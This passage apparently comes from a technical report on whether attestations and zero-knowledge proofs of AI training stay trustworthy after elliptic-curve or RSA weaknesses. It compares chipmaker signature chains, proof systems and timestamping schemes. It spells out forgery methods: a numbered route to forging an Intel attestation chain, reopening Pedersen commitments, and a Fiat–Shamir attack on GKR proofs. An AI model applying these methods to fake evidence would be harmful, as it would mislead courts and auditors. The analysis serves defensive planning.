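The next day the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, did name a curve, which Stone (2026), in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*, identifies as BN254. This curve supports pairings, and many Groth16 proofs use it. The Foundation warned that a system behind privacy services such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money (Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, then extended the warning to BLS12-381, a newer pairing curve (Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*).

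The break date is when somebody first has the knowledge and resources to exploit a weakness, even if the weakness has always existed. Stone dates the companies' discoveries to October and November 2026, but the companies won't publish exact dates, and they say American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. An intelligence agency could have made the same discovery years ago and kept it secret, so even an attestation from January 2026 may come after the break date.

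### Are 256-bit curves broken?

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded within hours of the NSA's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). He bases this on the advisory's list, which covers P-256, the usual form of EdDSA, and pairing-based systems (most of which use groups of about 256 bits) but omits RSA. Elsewhere, the advisory accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for the root keys of certificate systems. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without a machine to run it on, and the agencies mentioned no such machine.

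Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that the NSA's May 2025 guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect a new advisory to repeat these preferences whether or not anyone had found an attack. He attributes the urgency to AI getting better at mathematics while government systems take many years to change.

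This explains most of the list but not its treatment of shorter RSA keys. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, notes in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that 2,048-bit RSA is also missing from the NSA's approved suite, yet the advisory allows it for older equipment. By NIST's usual measure, P-256 is about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA, so it should be safer than 2,048-bit RSA. The NSA might have made an exception only where old equipment supports nothing better, or it might know that P-256 has become weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

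Later evidence favors the second explanation. On 3 December Google announced that, from 15 March 2027, its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. Chrome will continue to accept authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys, Garrett says. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier first called the advisory surprising, because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, so they might be more exposed to AI than the old ones. In an update to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), he wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he didn't know the details. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than it should be, even if an attack remains impractical.

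According to Stone, the New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness involves elliptic curves. One of the newspaper's sources said that only a weaker version appeared to be exposed. The newspaper could not establish how severe the problem was.

The warning about BN254 is only limited evidence against P-256. BN254 has a pairing, which an attacker can use to move the problem from the curve into another number system and solve it there. Cryptographers had known since 2016 that this made BN254 weaker than its designers intended. Ordinary signature curves such as P-256 have no usable pairing, so a new attack of this kind would not affect them. The evidence about P-256 comes mainly from Google's decision and Schneier's source.

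The evidence makes it likely that P-256 is weaker than its designers believed, but it doesn't show whether breaking one key would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. Anyone planning how to store evidence should treat late 2026 as a possible break date for P-256. It would be premature for a court to reject a P-256 signature from 2026 on these grounds alone.

### Which signatures the chipmakers use

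The three main chipmakers don't all depend on the same algorithms.

| Chip | Signature on the quote | Certificates above it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel server processors | P-256 | P-256, up to Intel's root |
| AMD server processors | P-384 | 4,096-bit RSA, up to AMD's root |
| NVIDIA H100 | P-384 | P-384, up to NVIDIA's root |

Intel is the most exposed, because every signature in its chain uses P-256, the curve that is now in doubt. Intel also uses P-256 for its revocation lists and statements about which firmware is up to date. In the system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, a forger who could break only P-256 could fake the Intel record of the training software, dataset and weights, but not the NVIDIA record of the graphics chip's configuration.

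P-384 offers a larger margin than P-256 against an attack that works on all curves. The best published attack using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps for P-256 and 2¹⁹² for P-384. If a new method reduced both exponents by a third, breaking P-256 would take about 2⁸⁵ steps, perhaps within reach of a government, while breaking P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸. P-384's extra length gains little time against a quantum computer.

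An AMD chain also contains two kinds of mathematics, and a forger needs to break only one. With P-384 broken, she could calculate the chip's own key. With RSA broken, she could issue a certificate for a key she made herself. If the curve fails in year B₁ and RSA in year B₂, the break date for the whole chain is

B = min(B₁, B₂)

The chipmakers expected these chains to last a long time. Intel's root certificate is valid until the end of 2049, and AMD's root certificate for Milan processors until October 2045. Both would expire before a European court decided the latent-injury case in 2055, and the mathematics behind their signatures may be broken long before then.

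The quote specifications that the three companies had published by 2025 defined no post-quantum signature. Intel's format had a code for P-384, but Intel listed it as unsupported. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have developed Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that protects the chip's identity. Its second version includes hardware for ML-DSA, which prepares future chips for post-quantum attestation, but a chip sold without that hardware can't gain it later.

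Software updates might still let older chips change algorithms. The permanent secret in an Intel or AMD processor is essentially a random number, so an update could in principle derive an ML-DSA key from it. The chipmaker would also have to certify the new key and protect the update with a signature that nobody can forge. NVIDIA instead burns a P-384 key into each H100, which makes the change harder. A developer buying machines in 2027 should ask the chipmaker for a date by which quotes from that model will carry a post-quantum signature.

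### Why a broken scheme is worse than a leaked key

A leaked attestation key compromises one machine. If somebody breaks the signature scheme, every public key in the chain becomes a way to obtain the matching secret key. That includes the chipmaker's root key, whose certificate anyone can download. A forger who could break P-256 would proceed as follows:

1. She takes Intel's public root key from its certificate and calculates the secret key.
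2. She issues certificates, with a start date in 2026, for a machine that never existed.
3. She signs a quote for any training run she likes.
4. She signs a matching revocation list and firmware statement, dated 2026.

Steps 2 to 4 take almost no work once she has the root key, and she never has to touch a server. Archiving Intel's lists from the time of the quote protects against a single leaked key, but step 4 defeats that precaution unless other evidence, such as a timestamp under different cryptography, shows that the lists existed in 2026.

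Replacing the root doesn't solve the problem. Hurst explains that an attacker who can forge certificates under an old root can deceive anyone who still trusts it, even if they also trust its replacement. Ordinary users can remove the old root once all their software has moved to the new one, but a court that removed it would have to reject every genuine quote from 2026 along with the forgeries.

A timestamped register of the machines' public keys still helps, but less than it does against key theft. A forger who needs the keys of 1,000 registered machines may not need 1,000 times the computation required for one. The best published attack on ordinary computers can reuse much of the work on one key for others on the same curve. The total work grows roughly with the square root of the number of keys, so breaking 1,000 keys takes a few dozen times as much work as breaking one. Nobody outside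 the companies and the government knows whether the new attack can also reuse work this way.

Garrett compares the cost of breaking a key with the cost of stealing it from a TPM, a security chip that stores the keys that identify a computer. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, so their owners have to choose between a possibly weak key in protected hardware and a strong one on an ordinary disk. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the P-256 key in the TPM is still safer, but he has no idea how much breaking it costs.

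For enclaves, the usefulness of a mathematical attack depends on who wants to forge evidence. A developer with its own Intel servers can extract a key for less than $1,000 with the physical attacks of 2025, so it has little use for a mathematical attack that costs a million dollars per key, unless it wants the root key. But an outsider with no access to the servers can use the mathematical attack, and so can a developer that has already scrapped them. Destroying a machine after training prevents anyone from physically extracting its key later, but it doesn't prevent them from calculating the key from an archived certificate.

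As long as keys can only be extracted physically, a court investigating a forgery can ask who had access to the machine. After a mathematical break, it would have to consider everyone with enough computing power and knowledge of the method, including the developer's opponents. Someone suing the developer could forge an attestation quote that falsely linked its model to stolen records, just as the holder of a trapdoor could falsely open an honest developer's commitment.

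### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

These disclosures have so far been less damaging to RSA than to P-256, but a September 2026 result surprised cryptographers, who had generally assumed that an attacker must factor an RSA public key before forging a signature. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that a team including Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it.

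The attack needs a server that signs any number a user sends it, as some privacy systems do by design. In a blind signature, the server signs a message without seeing it. This lets a website, for example, check that a visitor holds a valid token without learning who the visitor is. The attacker makes a very large number of requests and combines the answers, using a version of a method originally designed for factoring, to calculate a valid signature that the server never made.

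The team's attack took 1,380 core-years (years of computing on one processor core), spread over several months on an academic cluster. Factoring the same key would take an estimated 500,000 to one million core-years.

| RSA key length | Estimated steps for the new forgery |
|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 bits | 2⁹⁰ |
| 4,096 bits | 2¹¹⁹ |

Security agencies recommend that an attack should take at least 2¹²⁸ steps, so even a 4,096-bit key falls short when a server applies it to numbers the attacker chooses. Most RSA signatures are not vulnerable, because the signer first hashes the message and adds padding in a fixed format, which prevents the attacker from choosing the numbers. AMD's 4,096-bit root and intermediate keys sign padded certificates that AMD prepares itself, so this attack doesn't work on them.

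A developer should still check how any other service that signs its evidence uses RSA, because key length alone doesn't show whether the attack applies. The team wrote its program without AI tools and didn't use graphics chips, and it expects that both will "almost certainly" make future attacks easier.

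## Which proofs of training would stay sound after such a break?

Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could forge many published proofs of training, including those for the largest models. Proofs built only from hash functions would stay sound. Whether a proof is vulnerable usually depends on its commitment scheme. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a proof combines two largely independent parts: a protocol that checks the calculation and a commitment that fixes the data and weights. A developer can often replace one part and keep the other.

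Many training proofs check the calculation with a protocol called sumcheck. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of many terms. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, and the prover answers a random challenge in each round. At the end, the verifier needs only the value of the committed data, treated as a polynomial, at one random point.

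Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, give an error bound that separates the two parts. Their system proves fine-tuning by LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. In slightly simplified notation, a cheat succeeds with probability at most

ε ≤ (m·d + K)/|F| + ε_binding

where m is the number of rounds, d the degree of the polynomials, K the number of values the prover looks up in tables, and |F| about 2²⁵⁴. Even if m·d + K came to a trillion, the first term would be about 2⁻²¹⁴, and in a live exchange no amount of computing power would raise it. The second term is the chance that somebody can open a commitment to different data. It stays small only while discrete logarithms are hard to compute. After a break it rises to 1, because a forger can invent the calculation, wait for the random point, and open the commitment to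 whatever value passes the last check.

### Proof systems by assumption

| Soundness rests on | Examples | What a solved discrete logarithm allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings and a trusted setup | Groth16, PLONK with KZG | Calculating the trapdoor from the public parameters, then forging any proof that uses them |
| Discrete logarithms, no trusted setup | Hyrax, Bulletproofs | Opening commitments to different data, and so forging proofs |
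| Hash functions | STARKs, Ligero | Nothing |
| Lattices | LaBRADOR, Greyhound | Nothing |

Most developers choose between proofs based on elliptic curves and proofs based on hash functions. *PAC to the Future* (2026) puts the most compact curve-based proofs at around 128 bytes but notes that they are not secure against quantum computers, while STARKs rely only on collision-resistant hash functions. A system's name doesn't always show which group it belongs to. PLONK, for example, is a way of writing a calculation as equations, and some developers combine it with hash-based commitments instead of the curve-based KZG commitments.

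Lattice proofs are the newest group, and their main advantage is their small size. Greyhound, a commitment scheme from 2024, needs a proof of only about 50 kilobytes for a polynomial with a billion coefficients. Lattice proofs would survive a break of elliptic curves, but they generally use structured lattices, and Anthropic's results of November 2026 reduced confidence in those. That makes them a risky choice for evidence that has to last 29 years.

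### How a Pedersen commitment stops binding

Hyrax arranges the data in a square and makes one Pedersen commitment for each row. Torben Pedersen published the underlying scheme in 1991. To commit to a single number m, the developer picks a random number r and calculates

C = gᵐ · hʳ

where g and h are public points on an elliptic curve. (Multiplication here stands for adding points, and the exponent counts the additions.) Anyone can derive g and h by hashing a public text, so the scheme needs no trusted setup. But some number a satisfies h = gᵃ, and whoever can compute discrete logarithms can find it. Substituting gᵃ for h gives

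C = gᵐ⁺ᵃʳ

so the commitment depends only on the total m + a·r. To open it as a different number m′, the developer needs an r′ that gives the same total:

r′ = r + (m − m′)/a

As in the earlier KZG example, suppose 7 stands for a stolen medical record and 9 for a licensed one, and use remainders after division by 101. Let a = 5 and r = 10. The total is 7 + 5 × 10 = 57. To show 9 instead, the developer calculates r′ = 10 − 2/5, which is 50 in this arithmetic. The total is then 9 + 5 × 50 = 259, which also leaves a remainder of 57, so both openings pass.

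A single calculation of a lets every developer who uses the same g and h reopen its own commitments. An outsider who wants to frame a developer doesn't know m or r, so she must also calculate the discrete logarithm of C. This gives her the total exponent, and she can then pick any m′ and solve for r′.

A trusted timestamp on C doesn't prevent this kind of fraud, because the developer reuses the genuine commitment and lies only when opening it. Suppose a developer timestamped an honest proof of training in 2026, and discrete logarithms became easy in 2031. In 2037 the proof still shows that the committed model came from some dataset the developer had in 2026, but no longer which one. The same applies to KZG commitments.

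The developer could guard against this by also publishing an ordinary hash of the dataset in 2026, provided the hash and the Pedersen commitment cover the same data. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could train on stolen records, put those in the commitment, and publish the hash of a licensed dataset. After the break, it could open the commitment to match the hash. The proof therefore has to show that both cover the same data, or an inspector has to compare them before the break.

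### Lasting evidence and lasting secrecy

Pedersen commitments would still hide the data after such a break, a property called perfect hiding. The developer computes each commitment from the data and a randomly chosen number. For any possible data, exactly one such number gives the same commitment, so the commitment is equally likely whatever the data was. This guarantee covers only the commitment. Liao and colleagues claim secrecy for their complete proof only against attackers with limited computing power.

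If the developer publishes gʳ along with C, the commitment still binds after the break but no longer hides m. The value gʳ determines r, and r and C together determine m, so no amount of computing power would let the developer open the pair to anything else. This is called perfect binding. But an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can find r from gʳ, remove hʳ from C, and work out m. Both versions bind and hide until the break, after which the original only hides m.

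No commitment scheme can both hide the message perfectly and perfectly prevent the developer from changing it later. If only one message fits a given commitment, an attacker with unlimited computing power can find it by trying every message with every random number. If at least two messages fit, a developer with unlimited computing power can find a second one and open the commitment to that instead.

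Perfect binding is also impractical for training data, because a perfectly binding commitment would have to be about as large as the data. There are far more possible two-terabyte datasets than 32-byte commitments, which means many datasets must share each commitment.

A developer that wants both properties for decades therefore has to rely on some computation staying hard, and a hash function is the best candidate. The developer can hash the dataset together with a secret random 256-bit string. The developer would then need to find two inputs with the same hash to cheat, and an outsider would have to search through the possible strings to test a guess about the data. Both tasks remain impractical with SHA-256, even on a quantum computer.

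If the developer has to favor either hiding or binding, hiding is the safer choice. As with encrypted messages, once somebody has copied a commitment, no later step can keep its contents secret if hiding fails. A loss of binding, however, does no harm if the developer has already backed up the commitment with stronger evidence.

### What the published training proofs rest on

Early systems handled small models. In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters. According to Liang and colleagues, the 350-megabyte proof took over an hour to produce, with most of that time spent on commitments. The same year, the zkDL paper reported proving a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which doesn't require the number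 of training steps to be fixed in advance. Its proof stays at 1.63 megabytes as steps are added, but each step takes about 15 minutes for VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. ZkAudit, also from 2024, took 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

Proving thousands of such steps can take years. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, estimate that proving 150 passes over the data for VGG-11 would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They instead prove how stable the finished model's error remains under repeated small changes to its weights, which takes under 90 minutes. This proof is evidence of the model's quality, but it doesn't establish how the developer trained it.

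Liao and colleagues have since tested zkLoRA, a method for proving fine-tuning, on six much larger language models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On one A100 graphics chip, a step with a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. For the slowest model, the total was about 13 minutes.

At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 such steps would need about 2,200 chip-hours. Once the run has finished, the developer knows the weights at every step and can prove the steps in parallel, so 100 chips could finish the proof in a day. At $2 per chip-hour, the proof would cost roughly $4,500. Xia and colleagues report that proving a zkLoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. If the same ratio held for a full training run that cost $10 million, the proof would cost about $10 billion.

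zkLoRA's evidence would not survive the break, because its commitments are binding only while discrete logarithms are hard. It also uses BLS12-381, one of the pairing curves that came under suspicion in December 2026, although Hyrax needs no pairing. Moving to a curve without a usable pairing would protect it from attacks that exploit pairings but not from a quantum computer.

Liang and colleagues use the same curve and the same type of commitment in zkLLMPoT, which proves a model's test score rather than its training. They put the errors that don't depend on computing power below 2⁻²⁰⁹, and each of those that do at about 2⁻¹²⁸. The second figure would no longer hold if someone could solve discrete logarithms on that curve.

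*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of proof system open, so the developer can prove each fine-tuning step with either a curve-based system or a STARK. The developer then folds all the steps into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported. The design commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains.

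Even with the STARK, the design still relies on elliptic curves in one place. It counts how many records of each type the developer used, for example to enforce limits on medical data, and commits to these counts with Pedersen or KZG. After a break, a developer could open those commitments to false totals even if the rest of the proof held. A developer that wants lasting evidence should use hash-based commitments for the counts as well.

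In *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, Ray and El Jazmi (2025) use a STARK throughout their system for verifying back-propagation, the step that works out how to adjust each weight. They describe the system as quantum-secure, with a proving time that grows in proportion to the size of the calculation.

*ZKBoost* proves the training of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. For 100 trees, the whole proof took 19 to 53 minutes over a fast local network. But the prover and verifier must exchange 52 to 154 gigabytes during a live session, and the result convinces only the verifier who took part. She holds secret values that would let her make up a convincing transcript, so a court has no reason to trust her copy, although she can still testify that the proof succeeded in 2026.

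| System | What it proves, and for what model | Proving time | Still sound against a quantum attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training, about 1,000 parameters | Over an hour for the run | Only if the compact proof inside it is |
| zkDL, 2023 | Training step, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | No (Pedersen) |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Training step, 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes | Only with a quantum-resistant commitment |
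| ZkAudit, 2024 | Training step, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds | No (KZG) |
| zkLoRA, 2025 | Fine-tuning step, up to 13 billion parameters | 5 to 13 minutes with commitments | No (Hyrax) |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, 2025 | Fine-tuning step, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds | Only with a STARK and hashed counts |
| Ray and El Jazmi, 2025 | Back-propagation | Not reported | Yes (STARK) |
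| Sharma, 2026 | Training step, simple regression | About 3 seconds | No (KZG) |
| ZKBoost, 2026 | Training, 100 decision trees | 19 to 53 minutes for the run | Leaves nothing a later reader can check |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | Test score, up to 13 billion parameters | Up to 131 seconds | No (Pedersen) |

The times come from different machines and cover different tasks, so they show only rough magnitudes.

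### How durable are hash-based proofs?

A hash-based proof does not rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, but its soundness also depends on the parameters its designer chose. The prover encodes its data as a polynomial, evaluates it at several times as many points as are needed to determine it, and commits to the table of results with a Merkle tree. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so a false table contains many errors. The verifier opens a few dozen random entries and checks them for errors.

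Security depends on the number of entries checked, or queries. Suppose the table has four times as many points as necessary. Until recently, many designers assumed that a cheat would survive each query with a probability of about 1/4, so 64 queries would reduce its chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸. Mathematicians had proved only that the probability was at most about 1/2, which requires 128 queries for the same security. The 1/4 assumption is one of the proximity-gap conjectures.

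In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest of these conjectures, which designers had relied on. Other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. None of them found a practical way to forge proofs, and a slightly weaker conjecture could still justify nearly the same number of queries. In December the Ethereum Foundation asked teams building hash-based proofs for its blockchain to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026.

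A developer can't add queries to a proof it has already filed, so it should use the proven figure from the start. In a Merkle tree with a billion entries, each query adds 30 hashes of 32 bytes, so 64 more queries add only about 60 kilobytes per tree. The developer has to choose the number itself or follow its software supplier, since Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs.

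Stored proofs need a further security margin against quantum computers. A hash function determines which entries of the proof the verifier checks, so a forger can keep altering a false proof until the checked entries happen to contain no errors. If a proof has 100 bits of security, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on an ordinary computer but only about 2⁵⁰ steps with Grover's algorithm. At a billion steps per second, that would take 13 days. At 128 bits it would take 585 years, or about six years with 10,000 machines. Early quantum computers would probably be thousands of times slower, but a proof that must last until 2055 should have more than 128 bits. Checking more entries may not be enough to achieve this, because many fast proof systems work with numbers of only 31 to 64 bits. Their designers would also have to draw the random challenges from a larger number system.

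Apart from this faster search, the theory is reassuring. In 2019 Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved that a broad class of hash-based proofs stays sound against a quantum attacker who can run the hash function on many inputs at once. Their result relies on the quantum random oracle model, which treats the hash as a random function. Real hash functions are fixed programs that anyone can read, so the result does not strictly apply to them.

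In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov exploited this difference. They attacked a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that applies sumcheck to a calculation layer by layer, when a hash replaces the live verifier's challenges. Cryptographers call this replacement the Fiat–Shamir transform. The forger works as follows:

1. She writes a program that does the required calculation but also contains the proof system's own hash function.
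2. The program uses the hash to work out in advance the random point at which the verifier will check its output.
3. It then produces an output that differs from the one she claims but agrees with it at that point.
4. The verifier checks the point and accepts the false claim.

The attack works with any hash function, and the forger can disguise her program as one that gives the same results as an honest program. A developer that writes its own training code could try this. The reader's best protection is to insist on a published program that independent experts have examined and that contains no unexplained hashing. This protection is harder to apply to systems that fold many proofs into one, because their programs have to compute the hash to check the earlier proofs.

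The attack isn't a reason to prefer proofs based on elliptic curves, because two of them, zkLoRA and zkLLMPoT, also use sumcheck, and zkLoRA replaces the verifier's live challenges with a hash in the same way. The attack does not apply directly to STARKs, but they also replace live challenges with a hash, and nobody has proved them sound with a real hash function.

The choice of hash function also matters. Computing SHA-256 inside a proof is slow, so designers often use functions such as Poseidon, which are built from a few operations that proof systems handle efficiently. Poseidon dates from 2019, and cryptographers have studied it much less than SHA-256. They have broken weakened versions of it but not the full function. A developer could accept the extra computation and use SHA-256 for the commitment to the dataset, which may have to last longest.

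### Errors in the equations

Sound mathematics does not help if the equations describe the wrong calculation. The flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool was of this kind, and *ZKBoost* describes a similar problem in earlier proofs about machine learning. Proof systems calculate with remainders, so numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum. Suppose the prover has to show that 7 divided by 2 is 3 with a remainder of 1. The obvious check is

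7 = 2·z + r

with r less than 2. In arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, z = 54 and r = 0 also pass, because 2 × 54 = 108, which leaves 7. The cure is to require z to be at most 50, so that 2·z can't exceed 101.

Comparisons have the same weakness. XGBoost builds each tree by choosing the split of the data that most improves its predictions. If a cheating prover can make a smaller number look larger, it can pass off a tree the algorithm would never have built. *ZKBoost* adds range checks throughout the calculation to prevent this. Any proof system that works with remainders faces this danger, whether it uses hashes or curves.

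If the checking program has a bug, a later reader can run a corrected version. But if the equations left something out, the file proves a weaker statement than the developer claimed. No checking program can fix that, so the developer would have to make a new proof from its archived data.

She also needs the checking program. Liang and colleagues found public code for only one of the four earlier systems they compared with their own. A developer should archive the checker's source code and the full equations with each proof.

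### What choosing hashes costs

A final proof of 6 megabytes is nearly 50,000 times larger than one of 128 bytes, but it is still only about the size of a few photographs.

To save space, some developers make a hash-based proof and then wrap it in a Groth16 proof, which shows that the first proof passed its check. Anyone who keeps only the Groth16 proof is again relying on pairings and a trusted setup. A developer should therefore archive the hash-based proof too, after checking that it hides the training data. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call a proof "zero-knowledge" just because it is short, and some systems hide the data only when they add the Groth16 proof.

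Proving time is harder to compare. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a fast server processor to commit to and prove a polynomial with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) coefficients. If the time grew in proportion, a polynomial holding all the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model would take a little over six hours. Liang and colleagues needed about two minutes per billion weights for their curve-based commitments, but they used a graphics chip and did not count the rest of the proof.

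Hash-based systems also have a speed advantage. Curve-based proofs need numbers of about 256 bits, which a processor must multiply in several pieces, while many hash-based proofs use numbers small enough to multiply in one operation. In fine-tuning, the original weights never change, so the developer can also commit to them once and reuse that commitment for every step.

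## Can old evidence be renewed before its cryptography fails?

A developer can keep an attestation useful after its cryptography fails by proving that it existed before the failure. If P-256 signatures become forgeable in 2031, nobody can have used that break to forge an attestation that a newspaper or public log recorded in 2026. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) made this argument for signed documents in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*. If somebody timestamps a document and its signature before anyone can forge that kind of signature, the pair remains good evidence even after new signatures become worthless.

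The argument holds only if the timestamp survives whatever broke the attestation, covers the whole attestation, and is older than the first possible forgery. Good design can largely ensure the first two conditions, but no design can guarantee the third, because the date of the break may be secret.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, began with a service that receives a file's hash, adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the file, but a client could bribe it to sign a false date. Their solution was to link each certificate to the one before. The certificate for request number n is

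Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ the client, yₙ the hash of the client's file, and Lₙ a link to the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Suppose a developer's attestation is request 500 to a timestamping service, made in October 2026. The next client, a stranger to the developer, receives certificate 501, which contains the hash of that attestation. If the developer bribes the service in 2031 to put a different attestation at position 500, it won't match the stranger's certificate. A court can check as many neighboring certificates as it wants. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of clients longer than the court is willing to check.

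The links don't depend on the service's signatures, as Haber and Stornetta point out, so a linked timestamp can survive the failure of RSA and all elliptic-curve cryptography, provided the hash function stays secure.

Linking relies on strangers to keep their certificates. Bayer and colleagues reduced this dependence by hashing the requests together in a tree and publishing the single value at its root, for example in a newspaper. With a million requests, each client keeps only 20 other hashes (640 bytes at 32 bytes each) to connect a file to the printed value. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to replace copies in many places. The company Surety has used a chain of hashes since 1995 and was publishing its current value in the New York Times in 2018, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Somebody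 should also check that the service calculates each published value correctly. Buldas, Laud and colleagues needed such an audit to prove the security of their tree-based scheme in *Universally Composable Time-Stamping Schemes with Audit*.

Governments that sign an AI agreement may not trust any single timestamping service. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without one, in which the file's hash determines, effectively at random, which people on a public list must sign it with the current time. A cheat would have to keep altering the file until everyone selected was an accomplice. If half the people on the list were willing to cheat and 80 had to sign, this would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The list has to be long, so a treaty body would need to recruit universities and companies as well as governments.

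### Timestamp authorities, logs and blockchains

Many timestamps come from a timestamp authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The client sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) compares the authority to an independent witness. The standard doesn't require the authority to link its tokens to one another, so anyone who obtains its key can backdate a token, just as a thief with an attestation key can backdate a quote. A developer can cheaply reduce this risk by getting tokens from several authorities that use different algorithms.

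A public append-only log is a hash tree that keeps growing. The operator adds each new hash and regularly signs the latest root. The operator can give the developer an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes that connects one entry to the root, and can give anyone a consistency proof, which shows that a newer tree contains the older one unchanged. Browsers use such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so outsiders need to save and compare the roots.

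If the log's signature scheme breaks, a forger can sign a false root for 2026 but can't change the roots that other people saved. AT Protocol's *Post-Quantum Atproto* similarly says that the network behind the social app Bluesky has to replace its elliptic-curve signatures but can keep its SHA-256 hashes and hash trees. Operators also shut down old logs, so a developer should archive the inclusion proof and the signed root with the evidence.

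A developer can also anchor its evidence in a blockchain. A service collects many clients' hashes into a tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Each Bitcoin block contains the hash of the previous one, and making a block takes an enormous number of hash calculations, called mining. To backdate a file to October 2026, a forger would have to redo the mining from a block of that date onward and persuade people to accept the result. Breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin payments could let thieves steal coins, but it wouldn't let them alter old blocks. Block times can be off by an hour or two, which hardly matters here. The evidence could still be checked if Bitcoin stopped running, because the headers of all blocks so far take up less than 100 megabytes and anyone can archive them.

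Ethereum's history depends more on signatures. The validators who approve its blocks sign with BLS12-381, one of the curves that came under suspicion in December 2026. Someone who recovered enough old validator keys could sign an alternative history with little effort, and a later reader would need a separately saved record of the real history to tell the two apart.

| Source of the date | Who could backdate a file | If signatures break but hashes hold |
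|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority, or anyone with its key | Fails unless renewed |
| Hash printed in a newspaper | Someone who replaces the printed copies | Survives |
| Public log | The operator, if nobody else saved the roots | Survives if outsiders saved the roots |
| Bitcoin | Someone who can redo the mining | Survives |
| Ethereum | Someone with enough old validator keys | Survives if outsiders saved the history |

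### Two kinds of renewal

An authority's signature from 2026 will become forgeable one day too. The remedy is to put a new timestamp on the old one while it is still hard to forge. Let tᵢ be the date of timestamp number i and Bᵢ its break date. The chain holds if

tᵢ₊₁ < Bᵢ

for every renewal and the last timestamp is still sound when the court reads it. No single algorithm then has to last for the whole evidence term.

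In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed renewing a timestamp by timestamping only the old certificate, which contains the file's hash rather than the file. If the hash function later broke, a forger could look for another file with the same hash, and the old certificate and its renewal would fit both files. Haber and Stornetta corrected this mistake with Bayer the following year. The new timestamp has to cover the file and the certificate together, under a stronger hash function, so that a substitute file would not match the new hash.

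Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned the idea into an internet standard, noting that some signed records must last 30 years or more. The standard has two procedures:

- **Timestamp renewal** is for when the authority's signature algorithm is weakening or its certificate is about to expire. The archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new one for that hash. It doesn't have to open the original files.
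- **Hash-tree renewal** is for when the hash function itself is weakening. The archive has to read every file again, hash it with a stronger function, and get a new timestamp that covers the files and all the earlier timestamps.

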